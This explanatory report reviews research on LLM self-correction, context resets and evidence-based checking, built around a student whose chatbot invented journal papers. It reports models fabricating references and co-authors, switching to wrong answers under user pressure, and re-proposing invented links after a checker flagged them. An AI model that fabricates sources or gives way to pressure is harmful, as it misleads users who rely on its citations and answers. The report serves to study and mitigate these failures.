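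In a second experiment, Tsui measured how the internal activity of two small models differed when the same error was in the model's own output and when it was in the user's message. Tsui then shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's error without changing the text. This raised the share of school maths errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The model corrected 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the shift closed only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

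Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some tests they were slightly better at correcting errors in their own replies. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without long reasoning, corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own reply without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without turning on reasoning raised the rate to 86.8%. Models that reason before they answer may already avoid much of the problem for planted errors of this kind.

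Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They assume that a model builds each internal state by adding to the previous one, that its sensitivity to small changes is bounded, and that a single direction of growth dominates. They combine the effects of all the steps into one matrix and calculate its spectral radius, ρ, which indicates whether a small disturbance grows or fades when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

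The explanation is inconsistent. To account for the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, well below the 0.243 they measured for the word. But by their own theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. They did find a text blind spot in two models, but they estimate ρ at 1.22 and 1.31 for those models and accept that the threshold does not apply to them. They also attribute the blind spot to the model generating the error itself, but Tsui inserted all the errors as finished text in both conditions of his experiment.

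### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors are useful for measuring the blind spot, but the student has to deal with errors the model made on its own. Tsui collected such errors and moved them into the user's message. The models, all small (7 or 8 billion parameters), corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. For factual errors, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 14 of 130 (10.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 4 of 76 (5.3%).

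By definition, the models had left all of these errors uncorrected in their own replies, so even a few corrections show that they sometimes fail to use what they know. Tsui treats the figures as a minimum and states that 64.5% is a result of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in normal use. The uncorrected errors are harder to interpret. About nine in ten factual errors survived even when they seemed to come from someone else, and the simplest explanation is that these small models did not know the right answer. A larger model might do better, but it too may have no knowledge to draw on when the error is a reference to a paper that never existed.

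The benchmark also differs from the student's situation because it measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted while it is still writing. The student's request for a check prompts the model to look for errors, though having its own draft in context may still interfere with the check.

### Checking with the draft hidden

If the draft biases the check, it can be left out of the prompt. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a four-step procedure in which the model writes a draft, plans questions to test its facts, answers those questions, and revises the draft using the answers. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft, so it has to answer from what it learned in training and cannot simply copy its earlier claim.

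Hiding the draft removes one source of error but adds no information. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the procedure may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields. For example, a model that guessed a journal from the topic may make the same guess again.

Song tested a simpler version, which is to paste the finished text into a fresh session and ask for a review. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces (ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.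 All figures are percentages:

| Review | What the model could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the text | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Fresh session | The text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

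A fresh session did better than a second review in the old one, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.004). But it was not clearly better than a single review in the old session (p = 0.26). Song had claimed that advantage in the first version of the paper. When he later re-examined the records, he couldn't confirm the origin of one set of same-session reviews, so he excluded it. With that set included, the fresh session's advantage over a single review would still be statistically significant. That advantage came from the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2, against 25.0 and 23.7 in the other two.

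The comparison is also weaker because the reviews in the old session were in Korean, like the texts themselves, while those in a fresh session were in English. Song scored the reviews partly by matching keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. But Claude may also have reasoned better in English, and it isn't clear which effect was larger.

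For the student, the results by type of error matter more than the overall scores. The model found 48% of the factual errors in a fresh session and 50% in a single review in the old session. Neither rate is high enough to rely on, and removing the conversation made no visible difference. This seems to conflict with the large blind spot that Tsui measured, but Song's model was newer and he explicitly asked it to look for errors, which may overcome much of the problem.

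Song also reports that one session drafted his own manuscript and a separate session reviewed it, finding 15 errors, including numbers that didn't match between the abstract and the tables. The review missed wrong author names in seven of the 15 references, including three with invented co-authors. A later session that focused on the references caught these. Song does not report what that session checked the names against, so it may have had access to more than its own memory. The first reviewer missed the false names despite its fresh context, which suggests that a request to review everything is too general for checking references.

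### Applying this to the three papers

The student can hide the draft without special software by opening a new chat for each reference and giving only the title. She writes: "Do you know a paper with this title? If so, give its authors, journal and year. If not, say so." She then compares the reply with the original reference. She should avoid asking "Who wrote this paper?", which assumes the paper exists.

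She can't hide the whole draft, because any question about a paper has to identify it. Given an invented title, the model may produce a plausible journal and a familiar surname, just as it did from the topic the first time. If the new details differ from the old ones, at least one version is wrong. Matching details could mean that the paper is real or that the model made the same guess twice.

The comparison is more useful when false details rarely repeat. Suppose 60 of 100 references are real and 40 are fabricated, and the model reproduces the details of 90% of the real ones. If it also reproduces 20% of the fabricated ones, keeping only the matches leaves 54 real and 8 fabricated references, so the fabricated share falls from 40% to 13%. If it reproduces 80% of the fabricated ones, 32 of them remain and the share falls only to 37%. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai,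 so that fabrication did not repeat, but a stereotyped reference may be more stable than a date.

She can look up three papers in PubMed faster than she can open three chats, and the search can settle whether most of them exist. Hidden-draft checking makes more sense for a long list, where it can show her which references to look up first.

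## Starting again without the earlier conversation

The student keeps her original list out of the check by opening a new chat for each reference. She can also ask for her papers again in a new chat, because an invented paper that stays in the context may influence the next list even after she has objected to it. Removing the paper from the context is more reliable than telling the model to disregard it, since the model may not follow that instruction completely.

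The student also doesn't need to know whether the false papers, her objection or the apology is affecting the next reply, because a new chat removes all of them. But a reset can't give the model knowledge that it lacked the first time. If the model fabricates 35% of its answers to fresh requests like hers, she can expect a reset to bring the rate back down to 35% at best.

### Five ways to remove earlier text

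| Method | What the student does | Earlier text the model still reads |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Opens an empty chat and asks again | None, apart from stored material such as memory |
| Truncation | Cuts some turns and continues with the rest | The turns she keeps |
| Editing an earlier message | Goes back to a message from before the first false paper, rewrites it and continues from there | Everything before that message |
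| Neutral summary | Replaces the conversation with a short account that leaves out the false claims | The summary |
| Consolidation | Rewrites everything she has asked for as one prompt, usually for an empty chat | Her requirements, in their new wording |

Developers can easily truncate a conversation because their software can choose which turns to send with each request. In a chat service, the closest equivalent is usually to edit an earlier message, which continues the conversation from that point without the later turns. The student would have no earlier turns to keep, because the first reply already included a false paper. If she had spent ten messages describing her ward before asking for papers, editing the eleventh would keep that description and drop the false references.

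ChatGPT also lets users branch a chat, which continues it separately and leaves the original unchanged. A branch that starts after the false paper appears still contains it, so branching alone isn't a reset.

If a model writes the summary or the consolidated prompt, it may carry over its own errors, but the student's request is short enough for her to write the new prompt herself.

### What a new chat still contains

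In a new chat, the model may receive more than the student types. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps as possible sources for a reply. ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier material is likely to improve the answer. A second request for papers on naps and medication errors closely resembles the first, so ChatGPT may well draw on the old chat. OpenAI gives no figures on how often a false statement reaches a new chat this way.

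Deleting the old chat may not be enough, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately and the student has to delete those too. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats. She can instead open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. She can't change this setting once the conversation has started.

According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a new chat in a project, which groups related chats and files, can draw on the other chats there. The "project-only" memory setting blocks material from outside the project but not from the failed conversation inside it. Users can also save a reply as a project source. If the student had saved the first list this way, the invented paper would be among the reference material for every new chat in the project.

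Project instructions also apply to each new chat, so a user who starts again in the same project keeps any instruction to be brief. An example from OpenAI includes "Be concise", and demands for brevity made most models less reliable in Giskard's tests.

Claude also has memory and can search past chats. The search is on by default once an account has the feature, but users can switch it off, and each search appears in the current chat as a tool call. According to Anthropic, an incognito chat does not use Claude's existing memory or add to it. For a fresh start, the student should therefore use an incognito chat or an unpersonalised temporary chat, outside any project.

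### A false answer that outlasts its withdrawal

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports the main experiment on how well resets work. It tested seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. This gave 14 model–benchmark pairs.

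For each question, Shnaidman's software picked one wrong option at random, and the simulated user argued for it over three messages, first saying it might be the answer, then that they were pretty sure of it, and finally that it was definitely correct. The model replied after each message. The user then suggested that the model might ignore this preference, and in the last message told it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only. The reset was only verbal, because all the earlier turns stayed in the context.

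Shnaidman did not ask the models for written answers. He read off the probability that the model gave to each option letter and scaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1. The main measure is the hysteresis gap, named after the physical term for an effect that persists after its cause has gone:

gap = (probability of the wrong option after the reset) − (probability of the same option in a clean context).

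The gap is the wrong option's average probability after the reset minus its average probability in a clean context, which contains the question and no earlier conversation. The subtraction is necessary because some wrong options are plausible from the start. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral-7B gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.091 in a clean context. This rose to 0.915 under pressure and fell to 0.750 after the reset, which undid only a fifth of the increase. The gap was therefore 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659.

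| Model | Benchmark | Clean | After pressure | After verbal reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU-Pro | 0.099 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.734 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.058 |

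The results vary widely. Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to choose the wrong option on TruthfulQA than if nobody had mentioned it. The gap averaged 0.303 over all 14 pairs, but the averages calculated from the published values are 0.175 for TruthfulQA and 0.431 for MMLU-Pro. A verbal reset therefore did much worse on the harder benchmark, which is a bad sign for questions as specialised as the student's.

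These gaps often changed the answer. In a clean context, Mistral-7B got 163 of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions right. After the pressure and the reset, it got 131 of those 163 wrong. In one TruthfulQA example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked who objectively makes the best burgers. It chose the correct answer, that people disagree, but after the pressure and the reset it chose McDonald's.

### Other explanations for the gap

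To test whether a long conversation alone could affect a model's answers, Shnaidman replaced the pressure with the same number of neutral turns, and the average gap fell to −0.007. Pressure also made initially implausible wrong options more likely. In the third of cases where the wrong option was least likely at the start, its average probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.23.

Models might also repeat the letter they chose before, regardless of what it stands for. To test this, Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters for Qwen2.5-1.5B after the pressure. The model then picked the old letter about as often as chance would predict. However, it still picked the text of the promoted answer 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro, down from 73% and 79% with the letters in their original places. The content of the false answer therefore mattered more than its letter.

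The comparison with a simple mention of the wrong answer is less reassuring than Shnaidman suggests. He replaced the pressure with a single message that mentioned the wrong option in different ways, followed by the same final reset:

| Earlier message about the wrong option | Gap after the reset |
|---|---|
| None | −0.002 |
| A previous user claimed it, but the claim is not evidence | 0.046 |
| It is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
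| Some people mention it when discussing this question | 0.165 |
| Three messages of user pressure | 0.303 |

Shnaidman concludes that mere mention does not explain the effect, but it may explain a large part of it. One neutral mention of the option produced a gap more than half as large as three messages of pressure did. Even a plain statement that the option was wrong made the model more likely to choose it. On this evidence, the student would do better to leave "do not give me the Harris paper again" out of her new prompt and discard the invented reference herself if it comes back.

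### Which resets restored the baseline

Shnaidman then varied what came after the pressure. He counted a pair as recovered only if its averages over the 500 questions came close to the clean baseline on five measures. Among other limits, the wrong option's probability had to be within 0.025 of its clean value, and accuracy could fall by no more than one percentage point.

| What the model receives after the pressure | Is the user's advocacy still in the context? | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
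|---|---|---|
| Verbal reset | Yes | 2 |
| Retraction: the user admits the claim was wrong | Yes | 2 |
| System reset: the system prompt warns against unsupported user claims | Yes | 2 |
| Self-verification: the user asks for an internal check | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral summary | No | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction: the question and options, with user claims marked as excluded | No | 12 |
| Deletion | No | 14 |
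| Truncation to the final message | No | 14 |

The first four methods were of some use, although the table makes them look useless. On TruthfulQA, a verbal reset lowered Qwen2.5-14B's probability for the wrong option from 0.933 to 0.113. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 76.2% in a clean context. This still counted as a failure, though a user would accept that result for many purposes. Over all the pairs, however, the wrong option was still the model's first choice 41.2% of the time after a verbal reset, compared with 9.9% when the same reset followed no pressure.

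Removing only some of the pressure reduced the gap but did not close it. Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and cut the user's messages one at a time, starting with the most forceful. The average gap fell from 0.462 to 0.408 without the strongest message, to 0.278 without the two strongest, and to 0.001 without all three. So 60% of the original gap remained when the only pressure left was a remark that the answer "might be" the wrong option. The percentages are rough because there were only five pairs, chosen for their large gaps. But they suggest that a user who edits a conversation should go back to before the first mention of the false claim, not just before the worst exchange.

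### What the perfect scores mean

Deletion recovered all 14 pairs. According to the published prompts, the model received exactly the same text after deletion as in the clean baseline, and Shnaidman scored probabilities without random sampling, so the results had to match. He calls deletion an upper bound for this reason. Truncation was almost the same test, with a slightly different final message. The two rows do confirm that the model kept no hidden trace of the conversation once the text was removed.

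The neutral summary and the factual reconstruction are more informative, because in both cases the model read something other than the baseline prompt. But both were fixed templates, so no model had to summarise anything. The summary was identical for every question and stated that some answer options had come up and that no user claim counted as verified evidence. The reconstruction contained the question, the options and a note that user claims were excluded.

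Neither text named the promoted answer, so the summary's three failures and the reconstruction's two can't be due to the model reading that answer. The models were probably reacting to the changed wording, which can shift the averages past such tight limits. The experiment shows that a clean summary usually works as well as an empty context, but not that a model would produce a clean summary of a contaminated conversation.

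Returning a model to its baseline by deleting the conversation removes only the errors that the conversation caused. On MMLU-Pro, the seven models' accuracy after deletion averaged 37.2%, ranging from 27.4% to 45.6%. That is better than the 22.1% they reached after a verbal reset, but they still got most questions wrong.

Shnaidman also tried keeping the whole conversation in context and adding a block of trusted evidence to the verbal reset. Over all 14 pairs, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of questions on which the model preferred the promoted answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. On MMLU-Pro alone, accuracy reached 90.3%, far higher than with deletion. However, the evidence came from the benchmark's own reference material or correct answers, so the prompt more or less contained the solution. The result shows that a model can answer correctly despite false text in the context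 if the context also contains good enough evidence, though a user may not be able to find such evidence.

The student's case also differs because the model introduced the invented paper and the student never argued for it, whereas Shnaidman's user insisted on a wrong answer. Shnaidman's conversations did contain the model's replies, many of which presumably agreed with the user, but he always kept or removed them along with the user's messages. He acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

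*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports experiments that neutralised only the models' own earlier replies and then measured how well the models performed later in the conversation. The replies affected performance even when their length stayed the same, but removing their content improved some conversations and made others worse. A model's earlier replies can contain useful work as well as errors, so a reset may not always help.

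### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

A user usually starts again after noticing a bad answer. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, tried to automate the decision. Their software watches how uncertain the model is while it writes and resets the conversation when the uncertainty jumps. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each position *i*, the software takes the probabilities *P* of all the possible tokens *v* and calculates their entropy, *H*ᵢ = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*).
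2. It averages the entropy over the reply and subtracts the average for the previous reply.
3. If the increase is above a threshold τ, the model receives all the user's messages so far and rewrites them as a single prompt.
4. A new instance of the model, with no access to the old conversation, answers that prompt. The conversation continues from there.

Entropy is low when one continuation has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across several. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06 with natural logarithms. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69.

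The threshold differs between models. Khalid and colleagues ran each model on about 80 messages from maths conversations, recorded how much the entropy rose, and set the threshold at a percentile of those increases that roughly matched the model's usual success rate. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems when it gets them in one message, so they set its threshold at the 90th percentile, which was 0.2. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03.

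They tested five models on five of the tasks from the study by Laban and colleagues, in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. The two models for which they compared the method with restatement had these average scores:

| Model | All pieces in one message | Piece by piece | Earlier pieces repeated every turn | All pieces repeated at the end | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 57.7 | 71.8 |
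| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 66.3 | 75.6 |

By these figures, ERGO recovered 93% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 87% of GPT-4o's, while repeating everything at the end recovered 45% and 54%, respectively. Across all five models, Khalid and colleagues report that ERGO improved on the piece-by-piece scores by an average of 56.6% and reduced unreliability by 35.3%.

But the resets were too rare to produce the whole improvement. GPT-4o triggered one about every 51 pieces, and a question had about six pieces, so at most about one question in eight or nine had a reset. Even if every reset turned a certain failure into a success, the average would rise by about 12 points, half of the 24 in the table. By the same arithmetic, resets can account for at most 16 of GPT-4.1's 21 points and 21 of GPT-4o-mini's 27.5.

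Khalid and colleagues took the other scores from Laban and colleagues and did not rerun those conditions, so some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran their simulations. A handful of resets can't easily explain the size of GPT-4.1's gain on database queries. It scored 96.0 with ERGO, more than twice its piece-by-piece score and nearly 10 points above its score with everything in one message.

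The evidence for the smaller models is more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B triggered a reset about every five pieces, or slightly more than one per question. Khalid and colleagues also ran their own comparison of ways to time its resets, using 50 questions per task. When the task was to write calls to other software, ERGO's entropy-guided resets raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a reset every five pieces and 4.5 for random resets. ERGO also needed the fewest resets, so the timing seems to have mattered. On database queries, ERGO gained 40.0 points and the fixed schedule gained 26.1, but ERGO used 96 resets compared with 44, so the extra resets may explain the difference.

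Resetting more often did not always improve scores. When Khalid and colleagues lowered Llama's threshold to zero, so that any increase in entropy triggered a reset, scores stayed level or fell. They suggest that every rewrite risks losing a detail of the request. Each reset also takes two extra calls to the model.

None of the five tasks measured fabrication. The trigger depends on uncertainty increasing from one reply to the next, so it would miss the student's false paper in the first reply. It would also miss the second if the model invented it with about the same uncertainty. An ordinary chat window doesn't show the student the token probabilities that the trigger uses. She can still rewrite her own messages as one prompt and leave out everything the model wrote, as the method does.

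### Whether models notice that old context no longer applies

Nobody would need to reset a conversation if the model could ignore earlier turns once they stopped being relevant. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the easiest case, a sudden change of subject. They joined the beginning of one conversation to the beginning of another. For every user message, the model had to answer, decide whether the user was changing the subject, and list the relevant earlier messages. When the subject changed, the correct list was empty.

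The over-carry rate is the share of subject changes at which the model listed any earlier message at all. Half the tests inserted a cue such as "switching gears" before the new subject. The conversations came from a collection of factual questions and a collection of personal chats:

| Model | Factual, no cue | Factual, with cue | Personal, no cue | Personal, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2% | 87.7% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
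| GPT-4o-mini | 44.6% | 42.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 0.1% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 17.6% |

The better models almost never kept old messages when the subject changed between factual questions. They did worse with personal chats, where subjects overlap more. A cue helped the better models but hardly helped the two weakest models in the table. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues moved the change of subject to different points in the conversation, and most models were worse at detecting it when it came later.

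GPT-4o-mini's results on the personal chats resemble the student's experience with the apology. Without a cue, it had the highest F1 score of the ten models for detecting a change of subject (0.812), but it still listed old messages as relevant every time the subject changed. A model can identify a change of subject and still treat the old text as part of the task.

However, the list shows which messages the model called relevant, not which ones affected its answer. Sinha and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so the old conversation could still have influenced a model that gave an empty list. A model can also have a low over-carry rate without reliably detecting changes of subject. Phi-4, a smaller open model, kept old messages at only 0.2% of the changes between factual subjects, but its F1 score for detecting those changes was only 0.367.

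An earlier conversation can make a model less accurate even if it contains nothing false. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that models lost accuracy on text tasks after a conversation about a different task. They compared this with having no history, which is the relevant comparison for someone considering a reset. *Multimodal Task Interference* instead uses a history of examples from the same task as its baseline, because such examples can teach the model how to do the task. A user who clears a conversation containing such examples may lose some of that benefit.

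Deciding which earlier messages to ignore is harder with the student's request than after a change of subject. She is asking the same question again, so all the earlier messages are still on topic, including those with invented papers. To keep the two real references and ignore the false ones, the model would have to know which papers exist.

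## Supplying outside evidence

A firmer instruction can make the model more careful, and a new chat can remove misleading text, but neither supplies information about a paper that was not in the model's training data. One common view is therefore that another round of revision is worthwhile only if it adds new information, such as a search result, a database record or program output.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives this view some support. It compares revisions that models made with and without outside feedback. On 2,000 replies with deliberately introduced flaws, a large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed it 77.9% and 42.7% of the time. These scores don't measure whether the revisions contained fabrications. Since the large model fixed most of the replies without feedback,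 the view is too strong for revision in general. It holds better for facts the model doesn't know, such as whether a third paper on naps exists.

Evidence can also work without a reset, as it did in the test by Shnaidman in which the evidence nearly gave away the answers.

### Checking and revising in a loop

Systems that use outside evidence to correct an answer usually work like this:

1. Split the answer into claims that one can check separately.
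2. Check each claim against a source or with a tool.
3. Give the model the claims that failed, along with what the check found.
4. Have the model revise those claims and leave the rest alone.
5. Check the new version, and stop when nothing fails or after a fixed number of rounds.

The student can do this by hand. She has already searched PubMed for the three references, so she writes: "The first two references match PubMed. I can find no record of the third, and its DOI does not work. Delete it. Do not add another paper unless it appears in the search results below." She then pastes in the results of a new search and checks any paper the model picks from them.

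The pasted results are essential because a failed lookup shows only that one paper is fabricated, not which other paper is real. Without them, the model would have to guess again when asked for a replacement. The student's first objection was correct, but it failed because it gave the model no information to use in a revision.

Deleting a false claim and correcting a wrong citation are also separate tasks. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that does both in text that cites particular pages of a document. On an artificial test set, the system raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. One earlier method redirected citations to the right page well but couldn't remove fabricated claims, and another method's edits damaged 6% of the correct claims.

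### Checking whether links exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which found invented web addresses in models' answers, also tested a correction loop. The researchers requested each cited page. If the request failed, they searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a broken link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none. Pages that refused automated visitors did not count as broken. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" links may have led to real pages.

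The distinction between stale and invented links matters because a stale link may once have been a sound reference. About 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, were stale. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links, so all their broken links appeared to be invented. Medicine was one of the worse fields, with 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links broken.

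For the correction experiment, the researchers gave three models a tool that checks links in much the same way. Each model answered 435 questions from experts in many fields. Before giving a final answer, it could check its links with the tool and replace them.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Average rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 6 |
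| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 | 8 |

Gemini's setup allowed only two rounds. Claude took more rounds mainly because it cited more links and checked them all.

The improvement is large, but the final rates are less certain than they look. In the paper's separate count of every link the models proposed, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links were broken, compared with 0.7% of Gemini's and 0.5% of Claude's. The tool also couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. The researchers opened 600 such links from the main study in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of GPT-5.1's unclassified links were dead, they would add about 2 percentage points to its broken-link rate.

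### When the model ignores the result

In a preliminary experiment, the same loop failed with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live, and 48 invented links persisted through up to 14 rounds. The model called the tool and received the warning, but then proposed the same links again.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found a milder form of this problem in larger models. They gave Llama and Claude 3.7 models up to ten attempts at maths, science and general knowledge questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, wrote a hint without revealing it. Scores rose quickly for the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On difficult competition maths, even the best models remained 15–25% below that level. In multiple-choice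 tests, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

Detailed hints worked better than just telling the model that its answer was wrong. On the competition maths, they raised Llama-4-Maverick's final score by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. These are accuracy scores from models that are now old, but they suggest that the student should report exactly what her search found. If the model still returns the false reference, she can delete it. Developers can have their software remove links that fail the check, so the result doesn't depend on the model correcting its answer.

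### Getting the details right

Some fabrications are partial, like the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found on real papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the full publication details of 931 real papers. All three had web search, but only 50.9% of their references were entirely correct. Often a model found the right paper and then wrote some of the details from memory.

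Rao and Callison-Burch then gave each model its own reference and the matching database record, with instructions to prefer the record. After this step, 78.3% of the references were entirely correct, and the models had introduced errors into only 0.8% of the previously correct details. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, look up the record and write the reference in one process, they introduced errors into 4.8% of such details.

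Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that lookup and revision should be separate steps. This may be good advice, but their comparison was uneven. According to their published procedure, the separate lookup started from the paper's known web address or DOI, while the models in the combined process had to find it. Some of the advantage may therefore come from looking up the right paper rather than from separating the steps. The student has the correct records for her two real papers, so she can paste them in and ask the model to copy the details.

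### A working link may not support the claim

A reference can be accurate in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks both whether the cited work exists as described and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. In one example that a link checker would miss, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper required answers that do not change over time.

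Fan and colleagues tested models in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. They counted false or unsupported claims as hallucinations. Web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the same gap in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet their pages supported fewer than half of the claims. The strict scoring treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every preceding sentence without its own citation, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was not meant to cover.

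More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mixed up facts from too many sources. The student has only two papers and can read both abstracts to check whether the studies measured medication errors or only how sleepy the nurses felt.

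### Checking medical answers claim by claim

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a loop that checks an answer's content as well as its references. They wrote 160 questions about four European heart disease guidelines, and a practising doctor reviewed every question. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims, checked each against five retrieved guideline passages and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds.

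The experiment's four arms differed in how the software divided the guidelines into passages and which passages it could retrieve. Masimov and colleagues ran each arm three times on all 160 questions, producing 1,920 final answers. A loop converged if the verifier refuted nothing in its last round.

| Passages that the software could retrieve | Claims refuted at first | Of these, true hallucinations | Loops that converged |
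|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages from all guidelines | 141 | 63 | 86.0% |
| Small passages from all guidelines | 154 | 72 | 89.5% |
| Small passages from the relevant guideline | 157 | 71 | 85.2% |
| Small passages from the relevant section | 154 | 78 | 95.1% |

Limiting the search to the relevant section worked best, but it required knowing which section each question came from. A doctor with a guideline open might know this, but many users would not.

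Masimov and colleagues checked all 606 refuted claims by hand and found that 284 were true hallucinations. At the end, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error that the verifier was flagging. The researchers describe the drop from 284 to 32 as roughly an order of magnitude, but 284 is the number of claims, counting repeats across arms and runs, and 32 is the number of answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the comparable drop is from 284 claims to 49, or about 83%.

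Neither figure includes errors that the verifier never flagged. To estimate these, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors, all of them slightly wrong thresholds or recommendations. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 452, contained errors, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. If the estimate of 452 is right, the verifier missed more errors than it caught, and the share of answers with an error could be far higher than 1.7%.

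### Harm from a mistaken verifier

Of the 606 claims that the verifier refuted, 235 agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Counting all 606 as hallucinations would have given about twice the true number.

These false alarms also damaged the answers. Suppose the student's checker mistakes one of her real papers for another with a similar title and reports that the author names are wrong. If she asks the model to correct them, it may replace the right names with wrong ones. The next check could compare the new names with the same wrong record and pass them, so the loop would end with the error in place.

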